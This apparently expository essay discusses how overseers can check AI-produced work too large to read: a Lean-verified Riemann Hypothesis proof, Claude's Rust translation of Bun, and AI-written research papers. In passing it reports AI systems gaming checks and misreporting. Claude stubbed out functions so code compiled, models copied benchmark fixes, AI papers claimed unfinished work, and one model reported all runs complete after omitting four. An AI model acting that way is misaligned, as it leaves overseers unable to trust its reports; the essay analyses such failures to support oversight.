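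The reader also has to know that "riemannZeta" is the right function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … wherever that sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so the reader can use these theorems to confirm the definition without following how Mathlib builds it.

The proof, by contrast, has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. At a line a minute, one person would need about 139 years of full-time work to read it. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. People who formalize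 a large proof usually start from a blueprint, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every formalized statement and how they depend on one another.

Alpöge's four-page note only outlines the mathematics. The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes M times at each of N points, then N is at most D/M, so a polynomial that vanishes many times at the right points gives a good bound on how many of those points there are. Repeated zeros are detected using derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. According to the passages thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof instead uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long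 the chain should be.

In a footnote, Alpöge wrote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he relied on a machine-written summary and expected the Lean code to settle any doubt.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the code the day it was released. The table follows the order of the argument rather than chronological order. It uses the results he posted that evening in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), with some timings from HeadTopics.

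| Check | What it guards against | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing files and broken steps | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Hidden assumptions and missing proofs | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | Identical, byte for byte |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | Tricks during compilation | All accepted |
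| Run the proof through other kernels | Bugs in Lean's own kernel | nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes, con-leche in about 3; lean4lean accepted every file |
| Match the theorems against an independent statement of the problem | Proof of a different theorem | All five matched |

Five files initially exceeded lean4lean's step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the checkers are ordinary programs that anybody can run, so readers don't have to rely on one Claude's report of another's work. Dozens of people recompiled the proof, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

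On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly said they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the theorem's statement and its proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran the checkers on an inert export, a file that lists the steps of the proof but can't run code. This deals with the risk of malicious content in the original files.

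Some of the slowest runs hadn't finished by the next morning, including the kernel stages of the official Comparator run. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, had said he was waiting for that run. No check had rejected the proof. Maier also reports that some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual early checks. This is acceptable in principle, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, so the other kernels matter more.

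Volunteers also combined the proof with an older formalization to derive Robin's inequality, that the divisors of a number n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The inequality is true for every n above 5,040 if and only if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880. A reader who knows nothing about the zeta function can understand the inequality, so it gives a second way to check that the theorem means what it should.

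Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced another result the same day, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Their proof reportedly relied on an unpublished numerical certificate, the computer output that would let others confirm the calculations. Specialists might be able to interpret the certificate without much trouble once they had it. The Riemann proof posed a different problem, because mathematicians had every file on the first day but no way to understand them.

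### Making the proof shorter

Alpöge's note said that a written version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he had chosen not to publish. This was the only number in his release that nobody could check, but newspapers repeated it, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom said that it surprised him more than the proof did. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge explained a few days later that he found large numbers funny and hadn't expected anyone to take the page count literally. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and said that much of it might be unnecessary.

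Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that by the end of November a team of mathematicians had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, about 1/229 of its original length, and said that it was correct. If the report is right, nearly all of the original length was avoidable, but it was evidence only of how the code had been produced, not of an attempt to hide a flaw. The reduction matters to anyone who wants to study the proof, because one person reading a line a minute could finish the shorter version in about seven months of full-time work.

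Formal proofs are usually longer than written ones, and the ratio between their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). If that factor were 4 and a page held 40 lines, the short version would correspond to about 475 pages. This fits the more hopeful of two estimates in WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. In that article, the mathematician Abhishek Saha expects that a joint effort could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000.

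No complete explanation for human readers existed in late November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein had posted a draft to help colleagues with the methods. Alpöge planned a proper write-up and talks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

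The delay wasn't inevitable. In August 2026 Anthropic published an earlier result about the zeta function, which Claude had found while trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. It came with a paper by Claude, an examination by Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, and a Lean version that passed Comparator.

Alessandro Masullo had been writing a proof of the hypothesis by conventional means, about 900 pages long, and released it after Alpöge's announcement although it still had gaps. Specialists can read Masullo's argument, which they can't yet do with Alpöge's, but only Alpöge's is known to work.

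### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

Philosophers took up this question soon after the four-colour theorem was proved. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had expected a proof to be convincing, possible to write formally, and surveyable, meaning that a person could go through all of it. The four-colour proof wasn't surveyable, so anyone who accepted it was relying partly on an experiment with a computer.

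The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a machine-checked proof nobody can follow should not count as a proof. De Toffoli had argued earlier that a proof must be shareable, meaning that people with the right training can grasp the reasoning. On that view the 17 million lines are strong evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and perhaps that a proof exists, but mathematicians won't have the proof until somebody can explain it.

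Those who accept machine checking reply that the Lean kernel is a better referee than people. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* defends this against the objection that one computer is just checking another. Claude relies on statistical patterns and can be wrong in unpredictable ways, while the kernel applies fixed rules literally, and several kernels written in different programming languages are unlikely to share a bug. Twelve referees couldn't get beyond 99% certainty on the Kepler conjecture, and few people would deny that Hales had a proof by 2014, though nobody has read every step of it.

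Much of the disagreement is about what a proof is for. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and for mathematicians who use those results, the machine checks are as good as any referee's report. But a September 2026 declaration initiated by 25 Fields medallists, and quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis largely because they expected it to require ideas they could use elsewhere.

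Understanding a proof also helps when someone finds an error in it. In 1993 a referee found a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Specialists could tell which parts of the argument still held, and Wiles repaired the proof the following year with Richard Taylor. If someone found a flaw shared by all of Lean's kernels, and the Riemann proof depended on it, mathematicians who had only the code couldn't judge in the same way how much of the proof still held.

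## Large codebases written by AI

Lean's kernel can check a mathematical proof, but no comparable tool exists for most software. An overseer can open every file of a program and run it as often as they like without learning whether it does what its users need.

Jarred Sumner had this problem in May 2026 with Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines and the translation has about 780,000. The work took 11 days, and Sumner supervised it alone. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many memory errors, such as using memory the program has already released. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code.

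### What reading it would have taken

Estimates of how fast people can review code vary. Jason Cohen reported in 2006 that reviewers in a large study at Cisco found the most defects when they read fewer than 300 lines an hour. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) found that reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects.

At Cohen's faster rate of 300 lines an hour, reading the original Zig would take about 1,785 hours, or 45 working weeks. Reading the Rust version, which people now run, would take 2,600 hours, or 65 weeks. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, reading the Rust version would cost $260,000. That is more than the computing cost of the translation, which Sumner puts at about $165,000 at public prices.

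He relied mostly on other checks:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
2. One Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.
3. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the Claudes fixed.
4. The Claudes then worked on the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. On one of them, this meant 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million separate checks.
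5. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences, and read "a lot of the code" himself alongside the original.

At one point Claude made the code compile by putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

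By July he knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes these four:

| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rust drops a certain kind of check from released programs, and this check also did some necessary work | Live updating broke in some web projects |
| Zig ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, but the Rust equivalent stopped the program | Bun crashed on certain text files |
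| Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original could use 2,048 | Some projects exceeded the limit on long file names, which had fallen from 8.4 million to 270,272 |
| Bun processed color codes after filling in the text instead of before | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

Sumner also says the new version fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig version, including one that leaked about 3 MB of memory every time Bun built a project. Claude Code had switched to the Rust version in June, and he says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code.

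The first stable release followed on 20 August. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, lists 166 more fixed issues in October but doesn't say how many came from the translation, so the total number of faults it caused is still unknown.

### Approving more and commenting less

Most companies are adopting AI-written code more gradually. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked them to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the main code. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

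The number of reviewers grew much less than the number of changes, and people reviewed a smaller share of them:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged into the main code | 91% | 85% |

In April 2026 the average developer changed about 12,500 lines of code, up from 5,200 a month in early 2025. At 300 lines an hour, a colleague would need about 42 hours a month to read one developer's changes, up from 17.

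He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise. After an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that these measures miss many defects and provide little information about how easy the code will be to maintain.

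Flat revert rates are even weaker evidence of whether reviewers understood the code, because developers revert only the faults they notice. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes have a serious flaw, and developers notice and revert 3 of them. If flawed changes rise to 20 but developers understand the code less well and still notice only 3, the revert rate stays at 3% while the flawed changes left in the program rise from 7 to 17.

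Reviewers may also never have caught many of these flaws. He and colleagues cite a 2015 paper titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*. In that case, reading less code would raise the revert rate only slightly, but the company would still lose the other benefit of review, that more than one person knows how the code works.

Studies of other projects have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organizations, the share of changes reviewed by another person was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for other changes. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most of the open-source changes that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of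 the five AI agents it studied drew more comments than human changes did.

### How much a passed test proves

The earlier arithmetic for checking random steps also applies to testing a program on random inputs. An overseer who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a program that failed that often would pass all n tests only about 5% of the time. This upper limit is about 1% after 300 tests and one in a million after 3 million.

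A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high for popular software. People download Bun over 22 million times a month. If each copy carried out 1,000 operations, that rate would cause 22,000 failures. An attacker also doesn't choose inputs at random, and needs only one that works.

The 3/n rule applies only to inputs like those tested. The crash on leftover bytes in the earlier table happened only when certain text had an odd number of bytes, so a million tests on text with an even number of bytes would never have found it.

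The rule doesn't apply to Bun's 60,624 tests because they weren't a random sample of what users do. The Claudes also kept changing the code until it passed them. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full run. Passing a test after repeated attempts is weaker evidence than passing it the first time, because the AI may have fixed only what the test measures. An overseer could hold back some tests until the end. If the program passed 3,000 held-back tests on the first run, and they were a random sample of real use, its failure rate would probably be below one in 1,000.

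Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the project of changing some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says he skipped or deleted none, but this doesn't rule out changes. An overseer could settle the question by reading only the changes to the test files.

Since the translation, Bun's developers have also used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer has run the parts of Bun that read code and data files 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing mostly finds crashes and similar failures, because nobody has worked out the right output for each input. It would usually miss a case where Bun reads a file wrongly without crashing.

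### Tests that are wrong

A test can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. A model sees a description of a fault in real software and has to fix it, and the fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set. The 59.4% rate may not hold for the full set, because the 138 weren't a random sample.

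In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, another audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

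The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, the broken tasks they passed must make up at least 10% of the set. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. A model may also have seen the answer before. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the set after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories.

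In the terms of the first section, a test that is too strict lowers a, the chance that good work passes, and a test that checks too little raises b, the chance that bad work passes. An overseer can easily notice the first problem because somebody will complain that working code failed, but nobody will complain about the second until the program fails in use.

### Comparing with an older program

An overseer who has a trusted older program can run it and the new version on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, so the overseer can use as many inputs as the computers can handle.

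Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, had reported a memory leak and ran the same test on the Zig and Rust versions. The Zig version used more than 900 MB of memory after about 96 rounds. The Rust version never exceeded about 118 MB over 4,096 rounds. This was useful evidence because Prisma had its own reason to care about the result and hadn't written the new code.

A matching answer shows only that the two programs agree on that input, and both may be wrong. When Claude translated Bun from Zig to Rust, it copied an error that made the program go one place past the end of a list. The Rust version had a lower limit on file names, which made the error easier to trigger. Rust stopped the program when this happened, while the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have written over other memory.

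If the programs disagree, somebody still has to decide which is right. The Rust version was meant to behave differently wherever it fixed one of the 128 old bugs, but its crashes on leftover bytes were unintended.

Another program can sometimes serve as the reference, though not for software that does something new. Bun is meant to run anything written for Node.js, an older and more widely used JavaScript program. Bun (2026) reports that version 1.4 passes 403 of the 415 tests that Node's developers wrote for their web-server module.

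A close translation also helps people understand the new code. Sumner says anyone who understood the Zig version will understand the Rust one, because Claude kept its structure. That wouldn't be true of a program an AI designed from scratch.

### Review by another model

In Sumner's project, AI reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to find out why the code was wrong. In one case, Claude wrote code that freed memory that another part of the program was still using. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer caught the problem and proposed a one-line fix.

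A second reviewer helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose a translation contains 1,000 mistakes and each reviewer misses 10% of them. If the reviewers' errors are independent, about 10 mistakes get past both, but if they are copies of the same model and miss the same ones, 100 do. Sumner doesn't report how often both of his reviewers missed a mistake that someone found later.

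OpenAI's second audit allows a rough comparison between AI and human reviewers. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be. The biggest difference was over tests that check too little. Engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so the agents were weakest at spotting the flaw that lets bad code through. The engineers may have been too strict, but there was no task flagged for review by the AI that most of them thought had nothing wrong.

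In debate, as described earlier, a person judges the step on which two AIs disagree, but in the translation of Bun, another Claude usually decided how to handle the reviewers' objections. The software developer Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted 15,800 changes in a month from Bun's automated account and 790 from Sumner, who has described most of the project's proposed changes as Claude prompting Claude. Piirainen wrote before the stable release and was openly critical of the project, but his figures suggest that people could have read only a small part of the new code.

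### Proving that code meets its specification

A proof can cover every input, while tests cover only some. Rust's compiler already proves that ordinary Rust code, which makes up most of Bun, can't use memory it has released. Programmers can switch this protection off in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 27,000 lines of Bun, or 4%. Reading only these sections would take about 90 hours, but a mistake in the code around them can also make them fail. The compiler doesn't prevent errors such as the wrong package name.

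Other tools can check whether a program does what a written specification requires. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this, the programmer states what must be true of the result and software checks it for every possible input. Dafny accepts this program, which is supposed to sort a list of numbers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
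{
  b := [];
}
```

The second line requires the numbers in the result to be in order. The program returns an empty list, which has no numbers out of order, so the proof succeeds. The specification should also have required the result to contain the same numbers as the original list.

AI systems have become much better at writing code that meets a given specification. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on thousands of specifications in 2025. The models produced code with an accepted proof for 82% of those written in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Newer models would probably do better. Claude's Lean kernel, con-leche, is a much more demanding example, though its requirement, consistency, is unusually clear.

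Writing the specification is harder for a program like Bun. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, had about 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and people wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for it. At the same ratio, Bun would need about 18 million lines of proof, roughly the length of the original Riemann proof. AI systems can now produce proofs of that length, but nobody has written down everything Bun is supposed to do. Its tests are the nearest thing to a specification, but they cover only individual cases.

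An overseer could still ask for proofs of a few important properties. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way for the person installing a program to check such a proof:

1. The person installing the program publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only their own memory.
2. The producer sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. Software on the receiving computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to show, and checks that it does.
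4. The program runs only if the check succeeds.

The person installing the program doesn't have to trust the producer or read the code. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof is no longer valid for it or the altered program still obeys the policy. In an early trial with small programs that filter network traffic, Necula and Peter Lee found that each check took one to three milliseconds.

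Producing the proofs was the hard part at the time, and AI could make that much easier. But the person installing the program still has to choose the right policy, and a program can satisfy a policy about memory and still give wrong results. The sorting program above would pass, since it only returns an empty list.

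## Technical analyses with no formal statement to check

Lean can check a formal proof, and an overseer can at least run a program and look at the output. Neither method helps much with a research paper, a risk assessment or a safety report. These contain data and a conclusion, and no program can check whether the conclusion follows. The producer may have misread genuine data.

### Two papers with good engineering and bad conclusions

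In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main question from each of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and computers for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the AI's papers as if for the conference.

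One task was to find out whether changes to a language model's internal weights can measure and control its personality traits. The other was to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data.

The AI did all the engineering. It repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Both reviewers still rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

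Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask non-experts to review the papers, but the experts' objections suggest who else could have raised them:

| Objection | What a reader would need to notice it |
|---|---|
| A few warning signals failed, and the paper concluded that no signal of that kind could work | Careful reading |
| The main text and an appendix describe different detectors | Patience |
| The AI trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | A plain explanation of the measure |
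| The training data were probably too limited to produce the bad behaviour that the paper failed to find | Experience with similar experiments |
| The proposed detector largely repeats two published methods | Knowledge of the literature |

A non-expert could probably have raised the first three, given enough time to get through the prose. One reviewer found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", and the other called the paper he reviewed dense and heavily hedged.

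Judging how much a flaw matters is harder than finding it. The AI's own reviews contained most of the experts' objections, including that the failure of six hand-designed signals didn't rule out others. But the reviews listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the AI responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when they gave it the TabPFN question, but stronger models have come out since.

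### When the evidence isn't genuine either

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI models each attempted all 15, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition.

Of these papers, 90 didn't match their code, 85 reported some numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the AI hadn't completed. Only 21 passed every integrity check, and GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those. But Astra also did the grading, so it may have missed faults in its own papers that another judge would have caught.

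An overseer who sees only the finished paper can easily miss such problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 117 computer-science papers by three AI agents for *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as its estimate for human submissions to a leading conference. When other AI reviewers could also open the code and logs, the three agents' average scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. Results did not match the underlying files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code.

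Some of the drop in scores may be due to the change of reviewers. But the mismatches don't depend on the scores, because the researchers found them by comparing the papers directly with the files. An overseer should therefore ask for the logs with every analysis, even if a program or another person has to read them. The logs would have been little help with the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, because the numbers in them were real.

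### How people judge what they can't follow

In Cooper, Bennett and Sukel's *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), 54 mock jurors watched an hour-long video of a trial. A man claimed that workplace chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer, and each side called one scientist. The researchers varied only the man's expert, who had either impressive or modest credentials and gave the same evidence in either plain language or jargon.

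| Testimony | Credentials | Jurors who found for the man | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused his illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Impressive | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Impressive | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

The jurors were more likely to believe the expert with impressive credentials when the testimony was complex, but credentials made no significant difference when it was plain.

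The evidence from the verdicts is weaker than the paper suggests. The percentages for the two groups that heard complex testimony correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors in one and 10 of 16 in the other. If credentials made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, while the paper reports 0.1%. The gap in the probability estimates is more convincing. The jurors also gave their verdicts without discussing the case or hearing cross-examination, but cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws only some of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

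An AI's equivalent of a human author's credentials might be its developer's reputation or its benchmark scores. These are useful evidence about the average quality of its work, but they are the same for its good reports and its bad ones, so an overseer can't use them alone to tell which reports to trust.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether nonsensical mathematics impresses readers. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. He picked one of the abstracts at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper.

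The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract 1.3 points lower with the equation, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Ratings rose by 6.6 points among people from the humanities and social sciences and by 13.9 among those from other fields, such as education. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read 10 to 100.

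An overseer who reads only the summary of an AI's analysis is in a similar position to Eriksson's participants, although the participants were paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work and had little reason to be careful. The equation raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points, which would change only close decisions, but it should have lowered them. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most people knew that long reports were a bad sign.

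### Checks that don't require following the argument

An overseer can test an analysis by checking one of its predictions. Suppose the analysis is 70% likely to be sound, and a sound analysis would get the prediction right 95% of the time. If a flawed analysis would get it right only 30% of the time, a correct prediction raises the probability that the analysis is sound to 88%. If a flawed one would get it right 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 71%. The overseer should therefore choose a prediction that would probably fail if the analysis were wrong.

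The TabPFN paper shows how useful a new test can be. Its detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

Testing predictions works badly for rare events. If a safety report says that a machine will have a serious accident less than once in 10,000 years, an overseer would need to observe about 30,000 accident-free machine-years to be 95% confident of this.

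Replication can mean running the same code on the same data, which shows only that the producer reported the results accurately. The AI in Kirgis and colleagues' study provided a script for this, but its conclusions were still wrong. Replication on data that the producer has never seen is a stronger test because it guards against lucky findings. If an AI tries 60 analyses of data that contain no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 95% chance that at least one will look significant. If the AI reports only that one, the finding has just a 5% chance of passing a test on new data.

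The overseer has to keep the new data from the AI. In 23 of the 135 papers in Lee and colleagues' study, the AI had developed its method using data reserved for the final test. New data also don't help if they have the same faults as the old data. For example, a model trained on cheerful text would look cheerful if judged by its count of cheerful words, however many new texts it wrote.

The overseer can give the question and the raw data to a second analyst who hasn't seen the first one's conclusions. This can show which parts of the first analysis are sound. The expert who reviewed the TabPFN paper knew from his own work that the signals the AI had tried don't work, so he accepted that finding and rejected only the claim that no other signal could work. But two analysts can make the same mistake if they start from the same assumptions, and the AI's first ideas in both projects resembled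 those of the human authors. If the analysts disagree, the overseer may not know which is right.

An overseer can also break the conclusion into smaller claims and check each one. Lee and colleagues did this by turning the scientists' conditions into specific questions, such as whether each number in the paper matched an entry in the logs. Many of these checks need little expertise. For example, anyone can recalculate the probability behind Cooper and colleagues' verdicts because the paper gives the size of each group.

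Whoever produced the analysis shouldn't write the list of claims to check. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used the same schedule to check that it had finished, and reported that all 41 runs were complete. Even with a good list, checking each claim may not show whether the claims together support the conclusion. For example, the TabPFN paper's statements about its individual signals could all be true without showing that no signal works.

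### Naming the assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence for each step. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A small part of one might argue that a factory's alarm will miss fewer than one in 5,000 dangerous rises in pressure:

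1. Each of the two sensors misses 1% of dangerous rises, according to test records.
2. Either sensor can set off the alarm.
3. The sensors fail independently, so both miss the same rise only once in 10,000 times.

An overseer who can't follow the engineering can still ask about the third step. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a power supply that the two sensors share, both sensors fail together about once in 925 times and the claim is false. An electrician can find out whether the sensors share a power supply without reading the rest of the case.

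A safety case can leave out an important danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An AI asked to write a safety case for a system that its overseer wants to approve could make a similar mistake.

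### Relying on a reviewer

Most overseers will need a specialist or another AI to do some of these checks. This creates a second principal–agent problem, because the overseer can't easily tell whether the reviewer did the job well. The company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to read the reports. If 90% of the work is good, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 90% of the time, and the overseer may not notice for years that nobody is checking.

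Reading carefully doesn't make reviewers consistent either. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to separate committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

AI reviewers are cheaper, but some accept too much. Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the manuscript-only tool in their study, on 200 papers that human reviewers had already judged. They inferred from its reviews that it would accept 76% of the papers people had accepted and 52% of those people had rejected. If the human decisions were correct, this reviewer would be worth 7 × 0.76 − 9 × 0.52 = 0.64 with the payoffs used earlier, almost the same as the weak reader.

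The AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study used the same tool, which recommended accepting early drafts. Their other reviewers were much less optimistic, but both agents cited the tool's recommendation in their final reports. A producer who can choose which reviews to show has an advantage, because if three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, there is a 49% chance that at least one approves the flawed work. The overseer should therefore choose the reviewers and see every review.

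The overseer can measure how good a reviewer is by including some reports with deliberate flaws. A reviewer who approves everything fails this test immediately, but measuring a careful reviewer takes many flawed reports. If a reviewer misses 4 out of 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

As with the two AI reviewers of Bun's code, a second reviewer helps only by catching flaws that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of flaws, both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) when their errors are independent, but 20% when they miss the same flaws.

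Most pairs probably fall between these extremes. The third column of the table shows the case where 10% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest, so each still misses 20% of all flaws.

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, independent errors | Missed by all, partly shared blind spot | Missed by all, identical blind spot |
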